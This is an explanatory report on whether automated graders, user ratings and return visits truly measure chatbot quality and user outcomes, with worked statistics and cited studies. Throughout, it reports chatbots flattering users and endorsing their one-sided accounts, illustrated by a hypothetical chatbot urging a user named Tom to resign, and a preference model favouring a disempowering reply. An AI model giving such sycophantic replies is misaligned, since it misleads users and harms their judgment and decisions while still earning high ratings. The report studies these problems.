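# How valid are automated graders of chatbot conversations and their effects on users?

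## What automated graders do and what makes one valid

An automated grader is a program that assigns a score or a label to a chatbot's reply or to a whole conversation. Developers rely on graders because their chatbots hold far more conversations than people could read. The scores help them compare one version of a model with the next and decide whether the new one is fit to release.

Earlier automatic measures counted the words that a reply shared with a reference answer written by a person. They worked poorly, and their rank correlation with human ratings of dialogue stayed below 0.15, according to the history in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Many graders today are language models, like the chatbots they grade, and their use has spread fast. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues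 (2026) searched for medical studies that used one language model to score another system's output and found 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### One conversation through a grader

Suppose a man called Tom writes to a chatbot late one evening. His manager has criticised him in front of his colleagues, and he wants help writing a letter so he can resign the next morning. The chatbot replies that his anger makes sense, that the manager has plainly treated him with disrespect, and that leaving would be an act of self-respect. It then drafts a clear, polite letter. Tom clicks the thumbs-up button and sends the letter. Two weeks later, he has no other job and learns that he has forfeited an annual bonus the company would have paid that Friday.

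To grade this conversation, the developer's software pastes the transcript into a prompt for a second language model, with instructions to rate the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and to give reasons first. The second model returns a short explanation and a 5. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a grader of this sort takes in an item, a set of criteria, a mode of comparison (one item at a time, a pair or a list) and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation or suggestions.

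The software repeats this for, say, 1,000 conversations and averages the scores, so Tom's 5 contributes 0.005 of a point to the average. If the old version of the chatbot averaged 3.9 and the new one averages 4.1, the increase looks like progress to the developer.

Developers often use several graders in one test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a support conversation in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A language model checks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Ordinary code checks that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. Developers can require the agent to pass every grader, set a threshold for a weighted total, or combine the two.

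### Kinds of grader

The most common automated grader is the prompted judge, a general language model that receives instructions and a transcript, as in Tom's case. Of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 132 used some form of prompting. A pointwise judge scores one conversation by itself, and a pairwise judge picks the better of two. A developer can change the grader by rewriting its instructions, without any further training, but this can also change the scores. In one of the reviewed studies, a grader for medical education marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter.

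A rubric scorer grades a conversation against a written list of criteria, often with points attached. Chen, Liu and colleagues used one with seven dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5, to grade sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Empathy, pacing and need elicitation each counted for 20% of the total. A rubric scorer is usually a prompted judge with a more detailed prompt, so the two kinds overlap.

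Trained classifiers sort messages or conversations into fixed categories, such as "signs of self-harm" or "none". People or a larger model label many examples, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the labels. A classifier typically outputs a probability, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which a message or conversation is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

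A preference model learns from pairs of replies in which people marked the one they liked better. It gives each reply a single score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. The probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and they reflect what the raters liked. If those raters favoured warm, agreeable replies, Tom's would score well.

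### Four things a score may measure

Tom's conversation got a 5 for "helpfulness", which could stand for at least four things.

It could mean the quality of the reply, as a careful and informed reader would judge it. An employment adviser might admire the letter but still mark the reply down because the chatbot never asked about notice, savings or money owed. It could mean user satisfaction, as Tom would report it. His satisfaction was high that evening and presumably much lower two weeks later, so it matters when he is asked. It could mean the user outcome, which is what happened to Tom as a result of the conversation, and that was bad. It could also mean the absence of harm.

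Harm labels are easy to confuse with outcomes, but a harm label usually describes what the chatbot wrote, while an outcome is what happened to the user. A chatbot may give reckless advice that the user ignores, so the reply is harmful but nothing bad comes of it. Tom's conversation cost him his bonus, yet a classifier built to find self-harm or threats would correctly return "none" for it, because it has no category for encouraging someone to resign.

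An experiment found something close to Tom's case. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had the model GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend replies agreed with the poster's account of what had caused the trouble more often than the therapist replies did, by 13 percentage points. When 94 American adults rated a sample of the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, with no detectable difference among them. A helpfulness rating would therefore have missed a real change in the model's replies. The study does not show whether the change hurt anyone, because the raters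 were reading strangers' posts and the researchers did not follow the posters afterwards.

A computer can check some outcomes. Anthropic separates the transcript, in which an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database is much better than relying on the agent's statement, though the reservation can still be for the wrong trip. The check can also fail an agent that did well. In one simulated booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written.

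### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if its scores are consistent. If the same judge reads Tom's transcript five times and returns 5, 2, 4, 5 and 1, nobody should trust any one of those scores. Following a standard treatment in political science, Chehbouni and colleagues tie reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A judge that returns 5 every time because it rewards polite prose has a validity problem, which repeated runs will not reveal.

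Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises two classic threats to it. The test may leave out part of the quality, as when a helpfulness rubric doesn't check whether the chatbot asked for missing facts. Scores may also depend on something else, such as length. The primer stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. For example, Tom's 5 may be sound evidence about letter-writing but poor evidence about career advice.

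Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outside result that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent and predictive forms. A concurrent test would compare the grader's score with Tom's own rating that evening, while a predictive test would use his bank balance or employment months later.

A grader can be reliable without being valid, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the gap. They asked seven language-model judges, across four domains, whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Then they edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed put. Others changed the meaning, for example from a method that "may improve performance in this basin" to one that improves it in all basins, so the verdict should have moved. Human annotators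 decided which way each edit of meaning pointed. Two probabilities describe a judge:

- S, the chance that its verdict stays the same after an edit of style
- R, the chance that its verdict changes after an edit of meaning

A judge that always returns the same answer scores a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. When the cut-offs were set so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. They were grading scientific claims, not chatbot conversations, so the figures may not carry over, but even perfect stability under irrelevant edits doesn't guarantee a minimum R in either setting.

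Reliability figures can also mislead, because they can reflect the answers being marked rather than how accurately the judge marks them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were known. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient that rises when the items on a list tend to pass and fail together. It was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the error-free answer key, so the judge's score reflected a property of the answers, not its own reliability. In simulation, changing how varied the answers were moved the coefficient between 0.01 and 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

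### The statistics that describe agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but nearly useless for rare events. If experts consider 50 of 1,000 conversations harmful, a grader that flags nothing misses all 50 but still agrees with the experts in 95% of cases.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

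kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Chance agreement (p_e) is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. The experts use "harmless" 95% of the time and the silent grader uses it 100%, so p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.

Now compare a grader that catches 40 of the 50 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones.

| | Flags nothing | Flags 135 conversations |
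|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.39 |
| Sensitivity (share of harmful conversations flagged) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity (share of harmless conversations left unflagged) | 100% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | undefined | 30% |

Only the second grader is useful, even though its agreement is lower. Its precision depends heavily on how common harmful conversations are. If 5 conversations in 1,000 were harmful instead of 50, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 4 conversations correctly and about 100 incorrectly, a precision of roughly 4%.

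Li and colleagues cite a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language-model graders labelled the same material and often agreed on one dominant category, but their kappa averaged 0.118 across the comparisons.

Sensitivity and specificity also show which way a grader errs. Zhu's judge credited 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so a pass mark based on its scores would be too lenient. The lay readers in the Reddit study erred in the opposite direction. By majority vote, they spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinically trained raters had marked, a sensitivity of 60%, and their specificity was 86%.

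For scores on a scale, researchers often report a rank correlation such as Spearman's rho, which compares how two raters order the conversations. A rho of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. If experts give four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, rho is 1 even though none of the scores match. That grader would do for ranking two chatbots, but it would be dangerous to use it to release any chatbot whose average score exceeds 4, because its scores are one point higher than the experts'.

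### Why outside annotators are the usual check

To validate a grader, researchers usually have people who took no part in the conversations score the transcripts, then compute one of these statistics between their scores and the grader's. Outsiders can score a transcript at any time, even after the user has gone. For some targets they are also the right people to ask, since a doctor can see an error in medical advice that the patient cannot.

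Results on this test are often good. Among the healthcare studies that reported each statistic, Li and colleagues found a median agreement with experts of 83% and a median kappa of 0.78. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement with six annotators and a kappa of 0.71 for a judge used to find harmful patterns in chatbot replies. But agreement depends heavily on whose outside ratings count as the standard. One judge in the healthcare review matched at least one expert 83% of the time and the majority of experts 51% of the time.

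Agreement with human annotators is a weaker test of a grader when the target is satisfaction, because annotators must guess how someone else felt. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. They agreed with the language-model judges 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.337) and with one another only 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189). In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations about films, on 18 qualities. The reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for satisfaction. Averaging about five raters raised the reliability for satisfaction to 0.69, but that figure measures only how well groups of outsiders would agree with each other. Müller and colleagues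 point out that whether outsiders can infer what the user felt remains largely untested.

The grader that agrees more with outside observers can be the worse one. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, which are language models playing people with particular needs. Two human annotators, who were outside observers, agreed more with an external judge (kappa 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user's own ratings. But the simulated user had full information about the need, and its ratings better separated successful work from failed work.

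Researchers can compare a judge's scores with participants' ratings of their own conversations, and the agreement can be weak. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, ran four models on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had filled in surveys afterwards. The best rank correlation between a judge's scores and the participants' own was 0.32. Conversations with chatbots may differ from these, but in either setting, a judge's agreement with annotators would not reveal a weak match with participants' ratings.

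User outcomes are even further removed from the transcript. Chen, Liu and colleagues observe that researchers have validated word counts, trained metrics, language-model judges and crowd votes against human judgment, but have hardly asked whether the conversations people judge good produce good results. They compare this with surrogate endpoints in medicine, where a drug can improve a laboratory reading while patients get worse. Testing whether good conversations lead to good results requires data from after the conversation, such as a purchase, an exam result or a later survey. Tom's transcript, for example, ends with his thanks, and his lost bonus appears only in his employer's payroll records.

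## Ratings, preferences and return visits as measures of satisfaction

Tom himself gave his conversation a thumbs-up, which gives that rating an advantage over any score from an outsider or a language model. Users give developers some signals deliberately, by clicking a button or choosing between two replies, and others without meaning to, by staying, leaving or coming back. All of these signals are proxies for satisfaction, and each can have other causes.

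| Signal | What the developer records | Who supplies it | Coverage | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click beside a reply, sometimes with a reason | Users who choose to click | Few conversations | A passing mood, pleasure at hearing one's own view, a wish to test the chatbot |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies to the same message someone picked | Paid raters, or users whom the developer asks | Few conversations | Length, layout, warmth, a hasty click |
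| Session length | Turns or minutes | Every user | All conversations | A hard task, repeated failures, loneliness |
| Return visits | Whether a user is active again in a later period | Every user the developer can recognise | All such users | Habit, an employer's choice of tool, dependence |

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Most conversations never receive a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. The 372 people in their sample held about 6,300 conversations but rated only 0.6% of turns with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 98% of conversations got no rating. The researchers point out that people at work have little motivation to stop and rate their tools.

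Chatbots for casual talk have received feedback more often. Users of BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the public in 2022, left at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 19% of 227,637 conversations, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Only 31% of users left any, so the ratings don't reflect the views of the other 69%. Crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the unrated replies to be good, so the lack of a rating didn't mean that a user was unhappy.

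Asking users directly also has limits, because many don't answer. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) uses data from a chatbot competition in which users were asked at the end of a conversation to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to speak with the bot again. Users gave a rating in fewer than half of the conversations.

Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Anthropic warns that they tend to rate conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad. *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a study of Claude conversations, used a small model to discard conversations with little bearing on a user's beliefs, values or personal decisions, such as purely technical work. The model kept 22% of a sample of rated conversations, about three times the 7% it kept of a random sample. The two samples come from different periods,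 which may explain part of the gap.

A change in which users rate conversations can also look like a change in satisfaction. Among rated Claude conversations, the share with a thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better replies could explain this. But the share would also rise if many users once gave ratings mainly to report broken code and stopped because the code now works, even if nobody is happier with the personal advice they get.

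A user's like or dislike doesn't establish whether a reply was good. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that when crowdworkers reviewed replies that the chatbot's users had rated, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

### Choices between two replies

Asking users to choose between two replies to the same message shows which they prefer, while a thumbs-up on one reply doesn't show whether they would have liked another more. The task's difficulty and the user's mood can't explain the choice, because they are the same for both replies. Developers train preference models on these choices, so a few people's choices can shape the replies everyone else gets.

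The weakness of these choices is that people make them before they have acted on either reply, so most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, as Sharma and colleagues note. If Tom had seen a second reply that asked about his notice period and any money he was owed, he might well have picked the finished letter anyway because he was in a hurry. A choice also shows only which reply the user preferred, so if both replies flatter the user, it doesn't alert the developer to the flattery.

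### Session length and return visits

Conversation length can be measured even when users give no feedback, but what a long conversation means depends on what the user is doing. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting after a reply as a sign that the reply was poor. The paper acknowledges that this is a coarse proxy, since a user may stay only to complain angrily about earlier replies. A satisfied user may also quit because the chatbot has answered the question.

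In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Part of this difference arises because longer conversations have more chances to contain an annoyed message. Still, a long coding conversation seems more likely to indicate a problem than satisfaction. In the social chatbot competition, *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found no relationship between length and rating. Length did correlate moderately with the number of turns in which users praised the bot, but longer conversations also have more turns in which to praise it.

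In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, because less time in the product often means it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. It had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and in the same post it promises better measures of long-term usefulness than whether users liked an answer in the moment.

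Return visits have the advantage of coming later, when users may have found out whether the advice was good. But their link to satisfaction can be weak. Nam and colleagues scored the sentiment of each user's messages over four weeks and checked whether that user made any request in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. Their sample also excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, which left out many of the people who tried the assistant and gave up. Those who stayed may have had no better tool at work.

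Some people return because they can't manage without the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, across 40 to 300 or more exchanges, on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic estimates that severe reliance occurs in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. A developer who equated frequent use with satisfaction would count these users among its most satisfied, and one who used A/B tests to select for retention would favour whichever version kept them coming back.

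### Approval of disempowering conversations

The main purpose of the Claude study was to find out how often conversations with an AI could leave people less able to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment and divide it into three forms:

- Reality distortion: the user's beliefs become less accurate, for example because the AI confirms that a neighbour is spying on them.
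- Value judgment distortion: the user adopts the AI's verdict on what is right, wrong or important in place of their own.
- Action distortion: the user does something that doesn't fit their values, such as sending a partner a message that the AI wrote in full.

Tom's conversation has elements of all three: the chatbot endorsed his one-sided account, praised the decision to resign and wrote the letter.

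A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it with a visit to a doctor, which has this potential even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest, because the doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actual* if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. Tom's conversation contains no such sign, so it would count as potential at most.

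The researchers took about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, and the small model filtered them down to 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three forms of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same scale for four circumstances that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

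Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no actual value judgment distortion. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

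The accuracy of these rates depends on the classifiers. To validate them, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, producing 350 labels. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same label in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

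Fifty conversations are also too few to check the rates for severe cases. If Opus 4.5 wrongly called 1 conversation in 2,000 severe, about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion it reported would be false alarms, and a sample of 50 would almost certainly not reveal this. The filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. For actual disempowerment, the researchers had only a few examples to check against. The study's broad patterns, such as the contrast between relationships and software, are therefore more reliable than its exact rates.

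To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three forms, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, but the paper shows the size of the difference only in a graph. Topic doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers saw consistent patterns across topics.

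Approval fell well below the baseline in conversations with signs of actual value judgment or action distortion. This is partly a result of the method, because the classifiers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. In cases of actual reality distortion, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

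The ratings have two further limits. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so a user may have approved of a useful final answer but not of the distortion before it. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a reply that questioned their story or handed the decision back to them. Disempowering conversations may get more thumbs-up because people who seek reassurance rate generously, whatever the reply. The study does establish that a high approval rate is not evidence that such conversations are absent.

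### A preference model's scores

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies would favour disempowering ones. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a dubious claim or pleading to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most readily drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them.

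Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the reply with the highest preference score from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering picks changed little as the batches grew, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised disempowerment.

In individual cases, though, the preference model scored the disempowering reply higher. In one example, an invented user hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., has a report due at 5 and begs the assistant to just decide what to do. The first reply orders the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The second gives much the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The first reply scored 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the usual formula for preference models, the gap of 0.977 means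 that about 73% of people would choose the first reply.

The conversations were synthetic, and Opus 4.5, which decided whether each reply was disempowering, sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference between them. Even so, the test gives no reason to expect this preference model to reliably discourage disempowering replies.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Experiments can provide the comparison that the thumbs data lacks by randomly assigning different replies to similar people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 American participants.

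They first found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

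In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts based on posts of this kind. Each read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

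| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

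A developer who chose between these replies by quality rating or intention to return would have picked the sycophantic ones every time. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more. But the sycophantic replies left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or make changes. In their messages to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply made a detectable difference to people's judgment of the conflict.

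Chi and colleagues found no such preference for the more agreeable replies, but their raters read replies to strangers, while Cheng's participants judged advice about themselves or about a situation they had imagined as their own. Cheng's experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, a much sharper contrast than in Chi's study.

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This makes the effects harder to interpret, since some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel surer they were in the right. The experiments are strong evidence that ratings can rise while judgment gets worse, but they measured intentions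 straight after a single conversation and didn't test whether friendships suffered.

Developers can at least look for sycophancy directly instead of waiting for users to object. In a later study of people seeking guidance from Claude, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. It based new training data on the situations where this happened, and the rate for relationship guidance halved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

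### Do users knowingly defer?

A more charitable reading of these ratings is that people know they are handing over a decision and are glad to. Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings might reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and treating a doctor as an authority is usually sensible. The hungry user with a report due at 5 seems to be an example. Being told to eat does that user little harm, and being asked what sounds doable may be unhelpful.

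This defence is much stronger for actions than for beliefs, because people can knowingly let someone else choose for them but can't knowingly adopt a belief they think is false. Cheng's participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many didn't realise they were hearing their own side repeated. Tom may have been happy to let a chatbot write his letter, but he never agreed to overlook his bonus.

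Researchers would need evidence from outside the rated conversation to tell willing deference from harm. Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews, studies that follow people over several sessions, and randomised trials. One such trial could ask people facing a personal decision how much of it they want to hand over. Half would then get direct instructions, and the others would get the same advice with the decision left to them. Weeks later, the researchers would tell everyone what the advice had left out, ask whether they would want that kind of reply again, and record how the decision had turned out.

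If the people who had wanted instructions were still content with them and had done no worse than the comparison group, deference would be the better explanation for their high ratings. Regret, worse results or a growing inability to decide without the chatbot would point to harm. For users with false beliefs, even lasting contentment would be weak evidence that they were unharmed, because users in the Claude study who had acted on such beliefs kept giving thumbs-up. Someone would have to check those beliefs against the facts.

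## Inferring satisfaction from what users write

Most users never rate a conversation, but many react to a reply in their next message. A user who writes "thanks, that fixed it" is probably satisfied, and one who rephrases the same question probably isn't. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) proposes extracting such cues from chatbot logs by using a language model to label each reply based on the user's next message.

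This kind of grader doesn't require users to click anything, so it can cover many more conversations than thumbs ratings do. It can also help developers find particular faults. According to the software company ZenML, one feedback system for ChatGPT counts a correction such as "No, that's wrong" as a negative rating. The system helped reveal that one of the model's personalities kept bringing up goblins and trolls.

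### Learning a rubric from rated conversations

A developer could write a list of signs of satisfaction by hand. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, instead had GPT-4 derive the list from conversations that users had already rated. Their method, which they developed at Microsoft, is known as SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). It has three steps:

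1. **Extract reasons.** GPT-4 reads a conversation along with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It must rely on the text alone and may answer "none".
2. **Condense them into a rubric.** GPT-4 receives the reasons in batches of 100 and summarises the first batch in a short rubric. The software adds this rubric to the next batch, GPT-4 writes a new version, and so on to the last batch. The result is ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
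3. **Score new conversations.** GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present in an unrated conversation. If a sign is present, GPT-4 scores its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 10. An absent sign scores 0.

The conversation's total is

R = (sum of the satisfaction scores) − (sum of the dissatisfaction scores).

For Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot, the signs of satisfaction included thanks, follow-up questions and acceptance of the chatbot's suggestions. The signs of dissatisfaction included repeated requests, complaints about errors and abrupt changes of topic.

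Tom thanked the chatbot, took its advice and showed no frustration. If GPT-4 scored these three signs 8, 7 and 5 and found no signs of dissatisfaction, R would be 20. That would be a fair measure of how he felt that evening. But the rubric credits users who accept suggestions "without hesitation", and Tom lost his bonus because he acted hastily.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 Copilot conversations, 400 of which they used to learn the rubric, and on three smaller sets of conversations about bookings, films and similar tasks. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (also called sensitivity) into one number. The researchers calculated F1 for each label, then averaged the scores, weighting each by how common its label was.

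| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Conversations | F1 for SPUR | F1 for GPT-4 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Users, by thumbs | 50,000 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| MWOZ | Outside annotators | 1,155 | 59.0 | 53.6 |
| SGD | Outside annotators | 1,683 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| ReDial | Outside annotators | 1,387 | 66.3 | 57.0 |

SPUR labelled about 77% of the Copilot conversations correctly, compared with 52% for a ready-made preference model. The preference model may have done worse because it was trained on people's judgments of replies to others, not on judgments by the users themselves. A much simpler method did almost as well as SPUR, with an F1 of 73.3. It fitted a linear model to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each conversation's meaning. The rubric's main advantage on Copilot is therefore that developers can see why a conversation got its score.

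A rubric from one chatbot may not suit another. When the researchers replaced the Copilot rubric with one learned from the booking conversations in MWOZ, F1 rose by 20.8%, and eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new. One new sign was that the user had to settle for a less preferred option, which seldom happens in general chat.

Only the Copilot results test agreement with users, and those labels come from the minority who click thumbs up or down. To see what other users' messages might add, Lin and colleagues trained two small classifiers to recognise gratitude and negative feedback, then ran them on Copilot for a week. The messages contained less positive and more negative feedback than the thumbs ratings. A developer who switched from ratings to messages could therefore see measured satisfaction fall even if the chatbot had not changed.

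### Classifying the next message

In a 2025 study of ChatGPT for OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier that labelled each reply good, bad or unknown, depending on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, replies labelled good were about three times as common as those labelled bad in late 2024, and more than four times as common by mid-2025. The ratio was above seven for self-expression and 2.7 for technical help, but this doesn't mean the replies about self-expression were better, because people may thank a chatbot more readily in a friendly chat than when getting technical help.

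The researchers also compared the classifier with users' thumbs ratings. National Review quotes their finding that requests for information or advice scored better than other requests on both measures. That is reassuring about the averages, but the two measures could still disagree about many individual replies.

Human labels are also a weak check. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post that shares the study's title, notes that the human annotators' judgments of interaction quality had a kappa of only 0.13 with one another. The validation set contained just 149 public conversations. When people agree so little, a classifier's agreement with them is weak evidence that it is accurate.

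Nam and colleagues got much better agreement in their study of Google's coding assistant. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of developers' messages independently, with a kappa of 0.72, by following written rules:

| Label | Grounds for giving it |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Thanks or praise, a smooth move to the next step, or approval followed by a related request |
| Unsatisfied | Frustration, a correction, a question phrased as a complaint, a new error caused by the last suggestion, or an apology in the assistant's next reply |
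| Cannot judge | A new task or error with no comment, an unrelated question, or a message that remained unclear after about three minutes |

These rules make labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, an assistant that apologises at the slightest objection will make more of its users look unsatisfied. The rules also concern only the user's perception. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

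The automated grader in this study was simpler than the rules. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the sentiment of each message on five levels, from extremely negative to extremely positive. It often misread pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers used a model to extract the words the developer had written and rated those again. About 7% of all user messages were rated negative and 1% positive, a combined share more than 13 times the share of turns that received a thumbs rating.

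Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clear positive or negative sentiment. The correlation between the two was about 0.5, calculated from the published test statistic. In a sample of 50 messages from each category, the grader matched the human labels 75% of the time overall, with 85% agreement for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones.

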